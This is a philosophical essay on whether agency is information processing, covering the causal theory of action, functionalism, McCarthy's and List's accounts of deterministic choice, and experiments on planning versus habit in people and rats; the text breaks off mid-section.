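# Is Agency Information Processing? Computation, Intention and Artificial Agents

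## What does it mean to say that agency is information processing?

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely have things happen to you. Computationalism is the view that the mind is literally a computing system and that its core processes are computations. Anyone who accepts computationalism and thinks people are agents has to explain how the two fit together. One bold answer is that agency is information processing. On this view, considering what might happen, deciding what to do and doing it are all computations, and any system that runs the right ones is an agent, whether it is made of nerve cells or silicon. How strong this claim is depends on what an action is and how strictly we interpret the word "is".

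The word "agent" has looser and stricter uses. In the loosest sense, anything that brings about a change in something else is an agent, so agents are virtually everywhere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out. Philosophers usually reserve the word for beings that can act intentionally. According to *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, computer scientists typically apply it to systems that perform goal-directed tasks with external tools and real-time information. At that symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed three levels of agency. Minimal agency requires only goal-directed, adaptive behaviour. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those states and revise them for reasons. The dispute about computation mostly concerns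 intentional agency, because that is what the leading theory of action tries to explain.

### Raising an arm

Suppose a woman raises her arm to stop a taxi. If a muscle spasm had moved her arm along the same path, it would have gone up without her doing anything. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over when we subtract the fact that her arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. On a common reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes as contested, his question assumes that an action is a bodily movement plus some further factor, which we then have to find.

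On the standard theory of action, a movement counts as an action because of its causes. Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in 1963. He argued that we explain an action by citing a desire for some end and a belief that the action will serve it, and that this pair must also have caused the action. His argument for the causal requirement relies on cases where someone has more than one reason to act. Suppose Larry goes to the barber, where he could get a haircut and also a bottle of cream soda. He wants both, but he goes for the haircut. Either desire would make sense of the trip, so an explanation must do more than make sense of it. On Davidson's view, the desire for a haircut explains the trip because it caused Larry to go.

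Later versions put an intention between the reasons and the movement. For months, a person can want clean teeth and know that this takes a dentist, yet not go to one. Michael Bratman concluded that intentions, unlike desires, settle what someone will do. On the resulting theory, an event is an intentional action if and only if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes accidental routes, as when a climber's wish to be rid of his partner unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. An unintentional action is an event that is intentional under another description. Someone who flips a switch and thereby alerts a burglar does so unintentionally, but alerting him still counts as an action because the same event is intentional under the description "flipping the switch".

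On the standard theory, a being can act intentionally if it has what the encyclopedia's entry on agency calls "the right functional organization", meaning that its mental states would cause the right movements in the right way. This condition describes an arrangement of causes, with no mention of flesh or a soul. A computation is one way of specifying such an arrangement.

Some philosophers reject the first step. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and denied that calling an action intentional attributes to it any extra feature present when it is done. If she is right, the subtraction leaves nothing that could be a computation. Other opponents of the causal theory answer Davidson's argument with counterfactuals. They say that Larry would have gone without the soda but not without the haircut,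 and that this is enough to identify his reason. Causal theorists can ask what makes those counterfactuals true, and an obvious candidate is states of Larry that cause him to go. That reply seems good enough to keep the causal theory ahead of its rivals, but it does not settle the matter, and any remaining doubt about the causal theory applies to the computational account too.

### Intention and intentionality

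We speak of intention in three ways. A woman raises her arm intentionally. She raises it with the further intention of stopping a taxi. And she intends to catch the night train, though she has done nothing about it yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats the unity of these uses as the main problem in the field. Davidson at first thought that describing the intention with which someone acts was only redescribing the act in terms of a desire and a belief. He changed his mind because of cases like the night train, where there is no act yet to redescribe. Most philosophers have since followed him in treating an intention as a distinct state that settles what an agent will do and guides the agent in doing it. A system might still have one kind of intention without another, for example if it pursued some aim at every moment but had no plan for tomorrow.

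Intentionality is different from intention, despite the similar name. It means aboutness, the property of being directed at or representing something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the examples of a belief about the weather in South Bend, a blue line on a map that represents a river, and the needle of a fuel gauge. Intentions have intentionality, since they are about what someone means to do, but so do beliefs, hopes and fears. The needle also has intentionality, though it has no intentions. Its intentionality is plausibly derived, meaning that it comes from the needle's designers and users, whereas a thought seems to have original intentionality, which does not depend on anyone else's.

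Most of the difficulty comes from the word "intentional", which has two senses. An intentional action is one done on purpose, while an intentional state is one that is about something. The term "intentional agent" draws on both senses. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) describes such an agent as one whose behaviour is purposeful and is partly generated and guided by states that are about things. She thinks an intentional agent must also be flexible, unlike a bee that keeps flying at nectar behind an impassable barrier whatever the evidence before it. This flexibility requires the capacity to revise information rationally, and desires that can lose their influence when their object is out of reach.

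### A machine with two states

A computation, in the broad sense that matters here, is a process that turns inputs into outputs by following a rule defined over the states of a system. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, illustrates the idea with a device that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. A "machine table" gives its whole rule:

| Input | If the machine is in S1 | If the machine is in S2 |
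|---|---|---|
| 1 | emit "Odd" and go to S2 | emit "Even" and go to S1 |

If the machine starts in S1 and receives three 1s, it outputs "Odd", "Even", "Odd". Between inputs, its state serves as a memory of what has come in so far.

What is S1? The table gives no hint of a material, only of relations, and Block shows that these suffice for a definition. A system *x* is in S1 just in case there are two properties P and Q such that:

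- if *x* has P and receives a 1, it emits "Odd" and comes to have Q;
- if *x* has Q and receives a 1, it emits "Even" and comes to have P;
- *x* now has P.

P may be the position of a gear in one machine and a voltage in another. But outward behaviour alone does not determine what kind of machine something is. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates this with a table for a vending machine: a device made of any material is a machine of that kind if and only if it has inner states that stand in the causal relations the table specifies.

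The relation between an abstract table and a physical thing that runs it is called implementation, and a careless account of it makes the subject trivial. Block imagines shouting "one" twice at a bucket of water. Afterwards one could label the water's condition S1 at the first shout and S2 at the second, pair the heat it gave off with "Odd" and "Even", and declare that the bucket had counted. These labels fit only what happened to occur, whereas a true implementation would also have done what the table prescribes if the inputs had been different. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2011) requires that the causal structure of the system mirror the formal structure of the computation.

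In 1936, Alan Turing described machines of this general kind, with an unlimited tape for memory. Colombo and Piccinini recount in *The Computational Theory of Mind* that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts first linked them to the workings of the brain in 1943, and that Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor developed the link into a philosophy of mind in the 1960s. Fodor's lasting addition was the proposal that the mind computes over structured symbols, which combine like words in a sentence. He proposed this because a finite table has finitely many states, whereas there seems to be no limit to the things a person can believe or intend.

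### What the states of a mind are

Putnam proposed functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects rather than its material. A carburettor is whatever mixes fuel and air in an engine. By the same reasoning, an intention is whatever state arises from desires and beliefs, settles what to do and guides the body. This definition has the same form as the one for S1, but with many more states, input from the eyes and output to the muscles. In *The nature of mental states* (Putnam 1975, first published in 1967), the table is probabilistic. For each state and each complete set of sensory inputs, it gives the probabilities of the next state and of the motor outputs.

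Putnam's main argument for the view is called multiple realisability. The rival theory of the day identified each type of mental state with a type of physical-chemical brain state. Putnam argued that, if this were true, a hungry mammal, a hungry octopus and any hungry creature elsewhere in the universe would all have to share one such brain state. He granted that this was possible, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and are nearly alike. But the brain-state theory requires similar convergence for every mental state, and a single state with different physical bases in two species would refute it. The octopus and the mammal plainly do share a pattern in which lack of food causes the state, the state drives a search for food, and eating ends it.

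The argument has lost some of its force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism notes that some philosophers now think the brain-state theory may be less exclusive than Putnam's generation supposed. Even at full strength, the argument supports only the claim that the material is inessential, not that the pattern is computational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* stresses, computationalism is a claim about mental processes and functionalism is a claim about what mental states are, and one may hold the first without the second. Functionalists also need not accept the usual computer picture. Eric Schwitzgebel observes in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* that they may insist on embodiment by requiring particular concrete inputs and outputs and leaving only the relations between them abstract.

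### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim that agency is information processing is that a computation can model agency. A program might predict when the woman at the kerb will raise her arm, and how high. This version is easy to accept and implies little, since programs also model the weather without producing rain. Colombo and Piccinini make the corresponding point about reasoning. They argue that even if a Turing machine can mimic a human inference, it does not follow that humans infer in the way Turing machines operate.

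A stronger claim is that computation carries out agency. On this view, the process that leads from the woman's wants and beliefs to her arm's movement is itself a computation, and the program that models her is accurate only if it has the same steps. This is an empirical hypothesis about brains. It leaves open whether her action consists only of computation. For example, computers carry out a bank transfer from end to end, but the same program on an unconnected laptop moves no money, because a transfer also requires accounts, banks and law.

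The strongest claim is that to be an agent just is to implement a computation of the right kind. Putnam used the example of light to explain how identity differs from correlation. If light were only correlated with electromagnetic radiation, one could still ask what light is and why it accompanies the radiation. Saying that light is the radiation rules those questions out as confused. Similarly, someone who identifies agency with a computation denies that there is any further question whether a system that runs it really acts. Block distinguishes a functionalism that explains minds by providing something like a computer program for them from a "metaphysical" functionalism that says what mental states are, and success at the first does not by itself establish the second.

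Spelled out, the identity claim is a biconditional. For some class C of computations,

*x* is an agent if and only if *x* implements a computation in C.

Everything depends on C because, as Putnam remarked, every system is a probabilistic automaton under some description. He suggested that creatures that feel pain have an organisation that includes something like a preference ordering and a capacity to learn from experience. A theory of intentional agency would need something similar to both, to serve as desire and belief, and a state that serves as intention.

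One reading of the formula is that implementing the right computation is enough for agency. Chalmers defends a thesis of this form about minds in general, which he calls computational sufficiency. It has consequences that many people find incredible. Block imagines a vast number of people who together follow the machine table for a human mind and so serve as the brain of a robot body. If organisation is enough, the whole assembly has a mind of its own, and presumably acts. Putnam's version of the thesis, which is about pain, would exclude this case because it rules out any system whose parts separately have the relevant organisation. He added this clause to exclude swarms of bees. But if only organisation matters, as the rest of his theory implies, it is hard to see why it should matter that the parts have minds.

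Several other well-known objections apply to this half of the claim. John Searle uses his Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who manipulates symbols he cannot read, to argue that no program is enough for understanding. Others hold that a system needs a living body to have anything to act for. O'Brien describes a computer with states like beliefs and desires, which operate partly at random so that its designer does not fix each outcome. He asks whether the computer itself controls what it does or is only a place where causes interact. A system could also be enough of an agent to have intentions but lack the moral agency that praise and blame require.

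The thesis that agency is information processing implies that only information processors are agents. Simple organisms are a problem for this claim because they seem to act, yet may have no beliefs, desires or other states that represent the world. A computationalist can fairly respond by restricting the thesis to intentional agency and leaving minimal agency to another theory. A harder case would be a being that acted on beliefs and desires through a process that wasn't computation. It would refute even the restricted claim, but not its converse.

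The two halves are also hard to satisfy together. A computationalist who broadens C to include infants and octopuses risks including thermostats, and narrowing C to exclude thermostats may also exclude octopuses.

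## Can deliberation and choice be steps in an algorithm?

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed that a system has free will in the simplest sense if it computes the consequences of several possible actions and then does the one whose consequences it prefers. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella works out both outcomes, at least roughly, and picks the better one. A thermostat doesn't choose in this way, because it turns the heating on whenever the room is too cold without working out what would happen if it left the heating off. Computing the consequences and choosing between them can both be fully deterministic, meaning that the system's state and inputs leave only one possible outcome.

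McCarthy used "free will" to mean roughly what most people would call deliberation. He intentionally left out much that philosophers include in the term, such as knowing that one is free, being able to talk about it, and deserving praise or blame. He thought philosophers made too little progress because they insisted on treating the general case first, and he recommended starting with the simplest case, as AI researchers tend to do.

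### Result and Choose

McCarthy stated the theory in situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. In this language, Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that would follow if the actor did action *a* in situation *s*. A theory of Result describes what would follow from each action on the list, but not which action the actor will take. McCarthy calls such a theory nondeterministic, although it contains no randomness.

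The other part of the theory selects a road. For an actor with two possible actions, and in slightly simplified notation, McCarthy's formulas are:

Occurs(Does(*actor*, Choose(*actor*, *a1*, *a2*, *s*)), *s*)

Choose(*actor*, *a1*, *a2*, *s*) = *a1* if Prefers(*actor*, Result(*a1*, *s*), Result(*a2*, *s*)); otherwise *a2*

The Choose formula compares the two predicted situations and returns an action. The Occurs formula adds that the actor does whatever Choose returns. The theory of Result alone allows two futures, and adding these formulas leaves only one. So a deterministic process uses a theory with several branches to decide what it will do. McCarthy thought this also explained why people feel free, since they can introspect on the stage when they have identified their options but not yet picked one.

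McCarthy's own example is "greedy John", who can do A1 and have two million dollars or do A2 and have one million. John prefers any situation in which he is richer, and it follows from the formulas that he does A1. McCarthy suspected that this was about as simple as a system with free will could be.

Suppose a courier robot's delivery is worth 20 points minus the number of minutes it takes. Route A takes 10 minutes and crosses a flower bed, while route B takes 15 minutes and harms nothing.

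| Route | Minutes | Value if damage costs nothing | Value if damage costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 10 − 8 = 2 |
| B | 15 | 20 − 15 = 5 | 20 − 15 = 5 |

The robot takes route A if damage carries no penalty and route B if the penalty is 8, although the procedure for choosing is the same. The choice switches at a penalty of 5, where the routes are worth the same. The formula then returns B because the robot does not prefer the result of A.

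The robot might trample the flowers because its theory of Result omits the flower bed, so it predicts no damage, or because it predicts the damage but gives it no weight. An engineer would fix the first problem by giving the robot a better map and the second by changing its values. We make the same distinction between a person who didn't know that a path was newly planted and one who didn't care.

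Some of the simplifications are harmless. McCarthy says that adding more actions, or making the theory of Result probabilistic, would not change the nature of the account. He also notes that an agent never predicts complete states of the world, only rough descriptions of them. The courier's Result, for example, is a number of minutes and a yes or no about flowers. McCarthy says that working out what these descriptions should contain is part of the problem of building human-level AI.

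Two other omissions are more serious. The formulas start from a list of options, but people usually discard most of what they could do before they compare anything. McCarthy observes that this is why someone may say "I could do that, but I really can't". He also offers no substantial theory of Prefers. In the courier's case, preferring one result to another is just assigning it a higher number, and a critic can reasonably doubt that this counts as a preference. The formulas therefore show how a system that has preferences could compute choices from them, but not that computation is enough for having preferences.

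### Look-ahead and lookup tables

An ordinary program for noughts and crosses considers the moves open to it and what could follow from each. The game has only a few thousand positions, so a programmer could instead store a move for each position in a table. The two programs might play the same games. According to McCarthy, only the one that considers its moves has free will, so whether a system has free will "depends on its structure and not just on its behavior".

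The same contrast exists in chess. Ken Thompson's programs for endings with five or fewer pieces look up each position in a table instead of searching ahead. Building the table takes a great deal of computation to work out which positions lead to which, but this is finished before play begins, and the program doesn't compare options when it moves.

McCarthy credits the AI researcher Gary Drescher with a similar distinction. A situation-action machine has rules of the form "in this situation, do that". A choice machine predicts the outcome of each action and selects among the outcomes by their value. Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, illustrated choice with a simulated creature that will reach some fruit if it moves right and fall off a cliff if it moves left. It considers both, gives the fruit a positive value and the fall a negative one, and moves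 right. Drescher concluded that choice is "a particular kind of computation".

McCarthy thinks few animals pass this test. In his view, a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly does not compare catching the fly with leaving it alone. Much human action fails the test too, because people practise skills so that they can respond without stopping to compare options. A woman who has hailed a thousand taxis may raise her arm without considering any alternative. On the standard theory of action, she still raises it intentionally if her desire for a taxi and her belief about how to get one cause the movement in the right way. McCarthy's theory therefore describes something intentional agents sometimes do, but it is too narrow to be a theory of intentional agency.

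The best-known argument that the inner process matters, even if the moves are the same, is about intelligence. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every string of sentences that two people could type in that time and in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine does the same with the strings that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

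Such a machine is impractical. On one estimate that Block considers, it would need around 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, and that a merely possible counterexample refutes a claim about what intelligence is. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees with Block about what the example shows, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, reveals its lack of intelligence.

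An account of choice need not settle that dispute, because noughts and crosses illustrates the point with a table that anyone could build. A better reason to care about structure is that it affects how a system responds when the task changes. Suppose one courier compares routes and another has a table with the entry "from the depot, take A". They behave alike until the owner raises the cost of damage to 8. The first courier then switches to B, while the second keeps crossing the flower bed until someone rewrites its table. The programmer could add an entry for every possible cost in advance. But if ten features of the situation matter and each can take ten values, the table needs ten billion entries for this one trip. A system that computes consequences can handle combinations that nobody listed.

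For this reason, McCarthy conjectured that any successful program for the full game of chess must compare the consequences of different moves. His argument assumes that a program must either store positions or search from them. A trained neural network might do neither and instead respond to patterns in the position, so experiments are needed to find out whether it looks ahead.

McCarthy also suggested a way to detect the difference from behaviour. An ape pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or right, and the prize bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The ape can see the baffles, and the experimenter can set each one in two ways, which gives 64 arrangements. If the ape trains on 32 of them and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks we may conclude that it predicts the bounces. Success would rule out a memorised table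 but not quite rule out a shortcut, since the ape might discover a general rule about the baffles that gives the right answer without working out the prize's path.

### What a determined program can do

The obvious objection is that the courier never had a choice. Given its program, map and values, it could only have taken route A, even though its calculations included route B.

One version of this objection is that the choice was unreal or pointless because the result was already settled. Drescher replies that a computer adding up a column of figures was always going to get the same total, but it still has to do the addition. Similarly, the creature's safety depends on its considering the cliff. It avoids moving left because it worked out what would happen if it did. A fatalistic creature that saw no point in working this out would get less fruit and fall off cliffs more often.

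This shows that deliberation has effects in a deterministic world, but not that the agent could have done anything else. For that we need an account of "could", which McCarthy and Hayes (1969) had offered decades earlier in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They had a practical need for one, because a program that decides by evaluating the things it can do must have an exact sense of "can", and that sense must be consistent with the program being a deterministic machine.

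They represent the world as a set of simple machines that send signals to one another. To find out what one machine can do, they imagine disconnecting its output lines and feeding signals into those lines from outside. The machine can bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those lines would eventually produce it, whether or not the machine will actually send that sequence.

In their example, three machines all start in state 0. Machine 2 adds up the signals it receives. Machine 1 sends it a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step, and machine 3 sends it nothing. So machine 2 goes through states 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never in state 1. But machine 1 *can* put it in state 1, because a first signal of 1 would have done so. Machine 3 cannot, because anything it sent would be added to the 2 from machine 1. The system is deterministic, yet there is a definite difference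 between what machine 1 never does and what machine 3 is unable to do.

The courier can take route B in the sense that some series of commands would drive it along B if we disconnected its controller from its wheels and supplied the commands ourselves. If someone locks a gate on that route, no series of commands will work, so the courier can't take it. McCarthy and Hayes argue that a program should use this notion of "can" when it deliberates, because it has not yet computed what it will do. If it had to restrict its options to the action it was going to choose, it would need to know its choice before it began deliberating.

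What someone can do then depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at a person's joints, we get the silly result that he can jump over a building, because some motion of the joints would take him over it. If we cut further in, where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can't, because his muscles limit him. But he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned, since the right nerve signals would keep him upright. If we cut at an imagined "organ of will" that passes decisions to the rest of the brain, he can't dial the President's private number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that there is no single best notion of "can", and that people use several, sometimes in the same sentence.

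The method of cutting can also give disputed answers about what to choose. In Newcomb's problem, a very accurate predictor has placed either a million dollars or nothing in a closed box, next to an open box containing a thousand dollars. The million is there only if the predictor foresaw that the chooser would take the closed box alone. If we cut the chooser's output lines, the contents of the closed box stay the same whatever signals we supply, so taking both boxes always yields a thousand dollars more. Drescher thinks a choice machine should take only the closed box. He says it should work out what would be the case if it acted in a certain way, including what the predictor would have foreseen. He admits that he has no formal theory of this "would". Two machines with the same preferences and the same Choose formula could therefore act differently because they compute Result differently.

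A more general difficulty is that this "can" is close to an old definition of "could have done otherwise", which requires only that the person would have done otherwise if she had tried. The philosopher Christian List objects to that definition in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012). He describes someone with an obsession so deep that she could never try to do anything else. It may still be true that she would succeed if she tried, but we wouldn't say she is able to act otherwise. List therefore wants alternatives that are unconditionally possible, and he thinks a deterministic system can have them.

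### Alternatives at the level of the agent

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

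To find out whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard it as meeting them. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter faced several parties, evaluated them and picked one. List argues that such explanations presuppose options, so if we need explanations like these to understand a system, we have evidence that its options are real. He doesn't require the system to be unpredictable. List dislikes alcohol, and his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but the order is still up to him.

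McCarthy and List disagree about whether chess programs have free will. McCarthy thinks they do, because they compare the consequences of moves. List thinks a simple chess computer does not, because we can describe it equally well as a device with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. We can state a thermostat's rule in a line without mentioning goals, but the only manageable way to state a chess program's rule may be to say that it makes the move with the highest value. List concedes in a footnote that one might then say we are still using the language of choice. McCarthy's test seems better for deciding whether a system deliberates, since it depends on what happens inside the system and not on which description we find convenient.

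List's account of alternatives relies on describing one system at different levels. Each complete physical state amounts to exactly one agent-level state, but many physical states can amount to the same agent-level state. A set of possible histories is deterministic if any two that agree up to some time also agree at all later times. List shows that the physical histories can be deterministic when the agent-level histories are not.

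Suppose two physical states, *m1* and *m2*, both amount to a woman standing at a kerb and wanting to get home. By the laws of physics, *m1* can lead only to her hailing a taxi and *m2* only to her walking. But at the level of the agent, there is one starting state with two possible continuations. In List's terms, both actions are possible for her.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show why this kind of possibility is the relevant one. According to the Consequence Argument, the standard argument that free will and determinism conflict, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail everything we do if determinism is true. Nobody has a choice about the past, the laws or what they entail, so nobody has a choice about what she does. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) presses this point against List. If the woman was in *m1*, walking was never open to her. The coarse description merely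 omits whether she was in *m1* or *m2*. The article compares her to someone playing a video game who thinks two outcomes are available when the current state of the code allows only one. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher level phenomenon*, goes further with a probabilistic model, based on assumptions that List accepts, in which physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agent's level.

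List mainly replies that questions about what people can do belong to our best theories of human agency, and that those theories use the coarse description. He adds that we ordinarily talk this way too. When a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, the judge doesn't mean given the position of every particle. Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, finds this reply insufficient because it matters why we leave the particles out. If we do so only because we can't keep track of them, our freedom would depend on our ignorance.

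The courier raises another problem for List, who accepts that determinism at the psychological level would destroy free will. The courier is deterministic at that level, because once we know its options, predictions and values, we can use McCarthy's formulas to work out what it will do without knowing anything about its circuits. List can say that people are different because they sometimes act against their own preferences, so their preferences don't settle what they do. But then a program that always acts on its comparison would have no alternatives, and it would gain some if it became less reliable. It is hard to believe that freedom requires this sort of unreliability.

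Knowles proposes a different coarse description. When we ask what someone could have done, we should hold her external situation fixed but not her own desires and values. He argues for this from the way excuses work. "Anyone would have done the same in those circumstances" is a good excuse if the circumstances are external, such as a locked door. If they include everything about the speaker, it becomes "anyone exactly like me would have done the same", which excuses nothing. The proposal also handles some cases that defeat the old definition in terms of trying. If a hypnotist has made someone unwilling to go for a walk, she is not free to go, even if she would go if she wanted to, because the hypnotist's interference is an external constraint.

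On this account, the courier could have taken route B when the gate was open, but not when it was locked. This difference doesn't depend on ignorance, because an engineer who knew every line of the code would still need to know whether to unlock the gate or change the weight on flowers. So "could have, relative to a coarser description" is enough when there is a good reason to use that description, as there is here, and it gives a program all the alternatives that deliberation requires.

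It won't satisfy someone who insists that the agent must have been able to act differently with the entire past and all the laws held fixed. No deterministic system can do that, whatever it's made of, and people can't either if their brains are deterministic. So this is an objection to determinism, not to the idea that choosing is computing.

### Adding randomness

Making the courier indeterministic, by giving it a source of true randomness, can reduce its control over its route. For example, suppose damage subtracts 8 from a trip's value, so that B is worth 5 and A is worth 2. On one trip in ten, at random, the robot now discards the result of its comparison and takes A. Both routes are possible given the same past and the same laws, but when the robot takes A, nothing in its predictions or values explains why. The average value of its trips also falls from 5 to 4.7.

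List faces a similar worry about his own view. If several actions are consistent with the agent's state, the one that happens can look like a fluke. He answers by distinguishing what is possible for an agent from what is rational for it or what it endorses. Martin Luther, for example, could have withdrawn his criticism of the Church, but he refused, and refusing was what he endorsed. This is a good answer, but it means that an action is a choice because of the agent's reasons, not because the future is open. The deterministic courier also acts on its comparison of the routes.

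Randomness can be useful in competitive games, which McCarthy left out of his simple theory. If an opponent can exploit any pattern in a player's moves, the player may do best to choose moves at random. A program can work this out by comparing the likely results of random and predictable play. It then has a reason to randomise, and it can reach that decision by a deterministic process.

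## Do brains and machines compute possible futures before they act?

A programmer can easily write a program that compares the consequences of its actions, as McCarthy's criterion for choice requires. Nobody wrote the program for a rat's brain, a person's brain or a trained neural network, so researchers need experiments to find out whether these systems choose this way.

The hypothesis that brains compute possible futures before acting is older than AI research. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) described reasoning as a process with three steps. An engineer designing a bridge, for example, translates its girders and loads into numbers, derives other numbers from them, and translates the result back into the world by building the bridge. She can learn whether it will bear a train without sending one across. Craik pointed out that machines could do something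 similar. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to combine oscillations of different frequencies, so that its output rose and fell as the water would. Craik counted it as a model of the tide, even though it looked nothing like the sea, because it worked in the same way in the respects that mattered.

Craik proposed that patterns of nerve activity model external events in this sense. An organism that carried a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and pick the best. He admitted the physiological evidence was scanty.

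Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, placed this ability in a sequence of ways to adapt. "Darwinian" creatures adapt only through natural selection. "Skinnerian" creatures also learn by trial and error, which works well unless an early error kills them. "Popperian" creatures reject the worst options before trying anything, which Karl Popper said "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett argued that such a creature needs an inner environment with a lot of information about the outer one, because otherwise its selections would be no better than chance. But he warned against imagining a replica of the world, with a little stove in the head hot enough to burn a little finger.

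Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that Dennett sometimes counts an animal as Popperian if it merely uses information from its surroundings to filter which new behaviours it tries. By that standard, fish are Popperian, and so is any animal that can learn that a bell predicts food, even if it never considers what different actions would lead to. Godfrey-Smith requires something inside the animal that assesses the consequences of actions. People have this, and he thinks some mammals and birds might.

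A test he describes shows how demanding the requirement may be. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It could learn to look for fruit on windy days, or it could realise that it can shake the branch itself. In 2014, Alex Taylor and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning with a puzzle box. Two-year-old children realised they could cause the effect themselves. New Caledonian crows, which are famous for using tools, did not, and repeated whatever had brought them food.

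### Planning and habit

Psychologists and AI researchers distinguish two ways of learning to choose. In model-based choice, the learner predicts the likely outcome of each action and compares them. In model-free choice, it keeps a running value for each action, raising it when the outcome is better than expected and lowering it when worse. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, explain the trade-off between them. Planning takes time and computation, but a planner can adjust its choices as soon as it learns that something has changed. Model-free choice is quick and takes little computation, but the learner discards everything about an outcome except how good it was.

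The traditional test uses two levers that deliver pellets of different flavours. After an animal has learned to press both, experimenters make one flavour unpleasant by pairing it with illness away from the levers. They then let the animal press the levers again but deliver no pellets. An animal that predicts which flavour each lever brings will avoid the lever for the spoiled flavour. An animal that relies on stored values will press both as before, because it learned those values when both flavours were good. Animals usually pass this test early in training but may fail it after long practice under suitable conditions. Researchers commonly interpret this failure as a shift from planning to habit.

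Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a test that people could repeat many times. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between options A and B. A usually led to a screen of one colour, say pink, and B to a screen of another, say blue, but each option led to the other colour 30% of the time. On that screen, people chose between two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances changed slowly, so people had to keep learning.

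The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone values everything at 0.5, chooses A, lands unexpectedly on blue and wins. Her estimate for blue rises to 0.6. The two strategies now recommend different choices:

| Strategy | Value of A | Value of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free: A was followed by a win | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Model-based: blue is better than it seemed | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57 | B |

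The participants used both strategies. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as the model-free strategy predicts, but this effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as the model-based strategy predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based, though individuals varied a good deal.

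The researchers also scanned people's brains as they played, focusing on the ventral striatum, where activity tracks the difference between expected and actual reward. This activity reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, and the model-based influence was stronger in people whose choices were more model-based. This conflicts with the usual theory, in which the signal belongs to the model-free system and should not depend on the structure of the task. Daw and colleagues concluded that the brain may not have a separate model-free learner.

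Akam and colleagues found that a player could look like a planner in this kind of test by following the rule "after a win on blue, choose B; after a win on pink, choose A". She would only be matching the last result to a stored response, much like a program that plays noughts and crosses from a table. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, showed that some small changes to the design can make even purely model-free players produce the pattern that researchers usually attribute to planning. Planning also brings no advantage in the original task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best planner won on 55.7% of trials and the best simple habit learner on 55.8%.

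One remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that A starts leading mostly to blue. A fixed rule linking wins on blue to B then stops working, while a planner only has to update its model. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used this design and traced the prediction of future states to a region of the frontal cortex. Akam and colleagues still think there is strong evidence that people plan in the original task if experimenters explain the transitions in advance. The finding that people mix strategies is more secure than the 39% figure, which is best taken as a rough estimate from one task.

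### Paths that a rat has not yet taken

These experiments infer planning from choices. Recordings from rats provide more direct evidence, because researchers can decode which places the brain is representing. The hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can tell roughly where a rat is. But sometimes the cells fire in a rapid sequence that corresponds to a path the rat is not taking.

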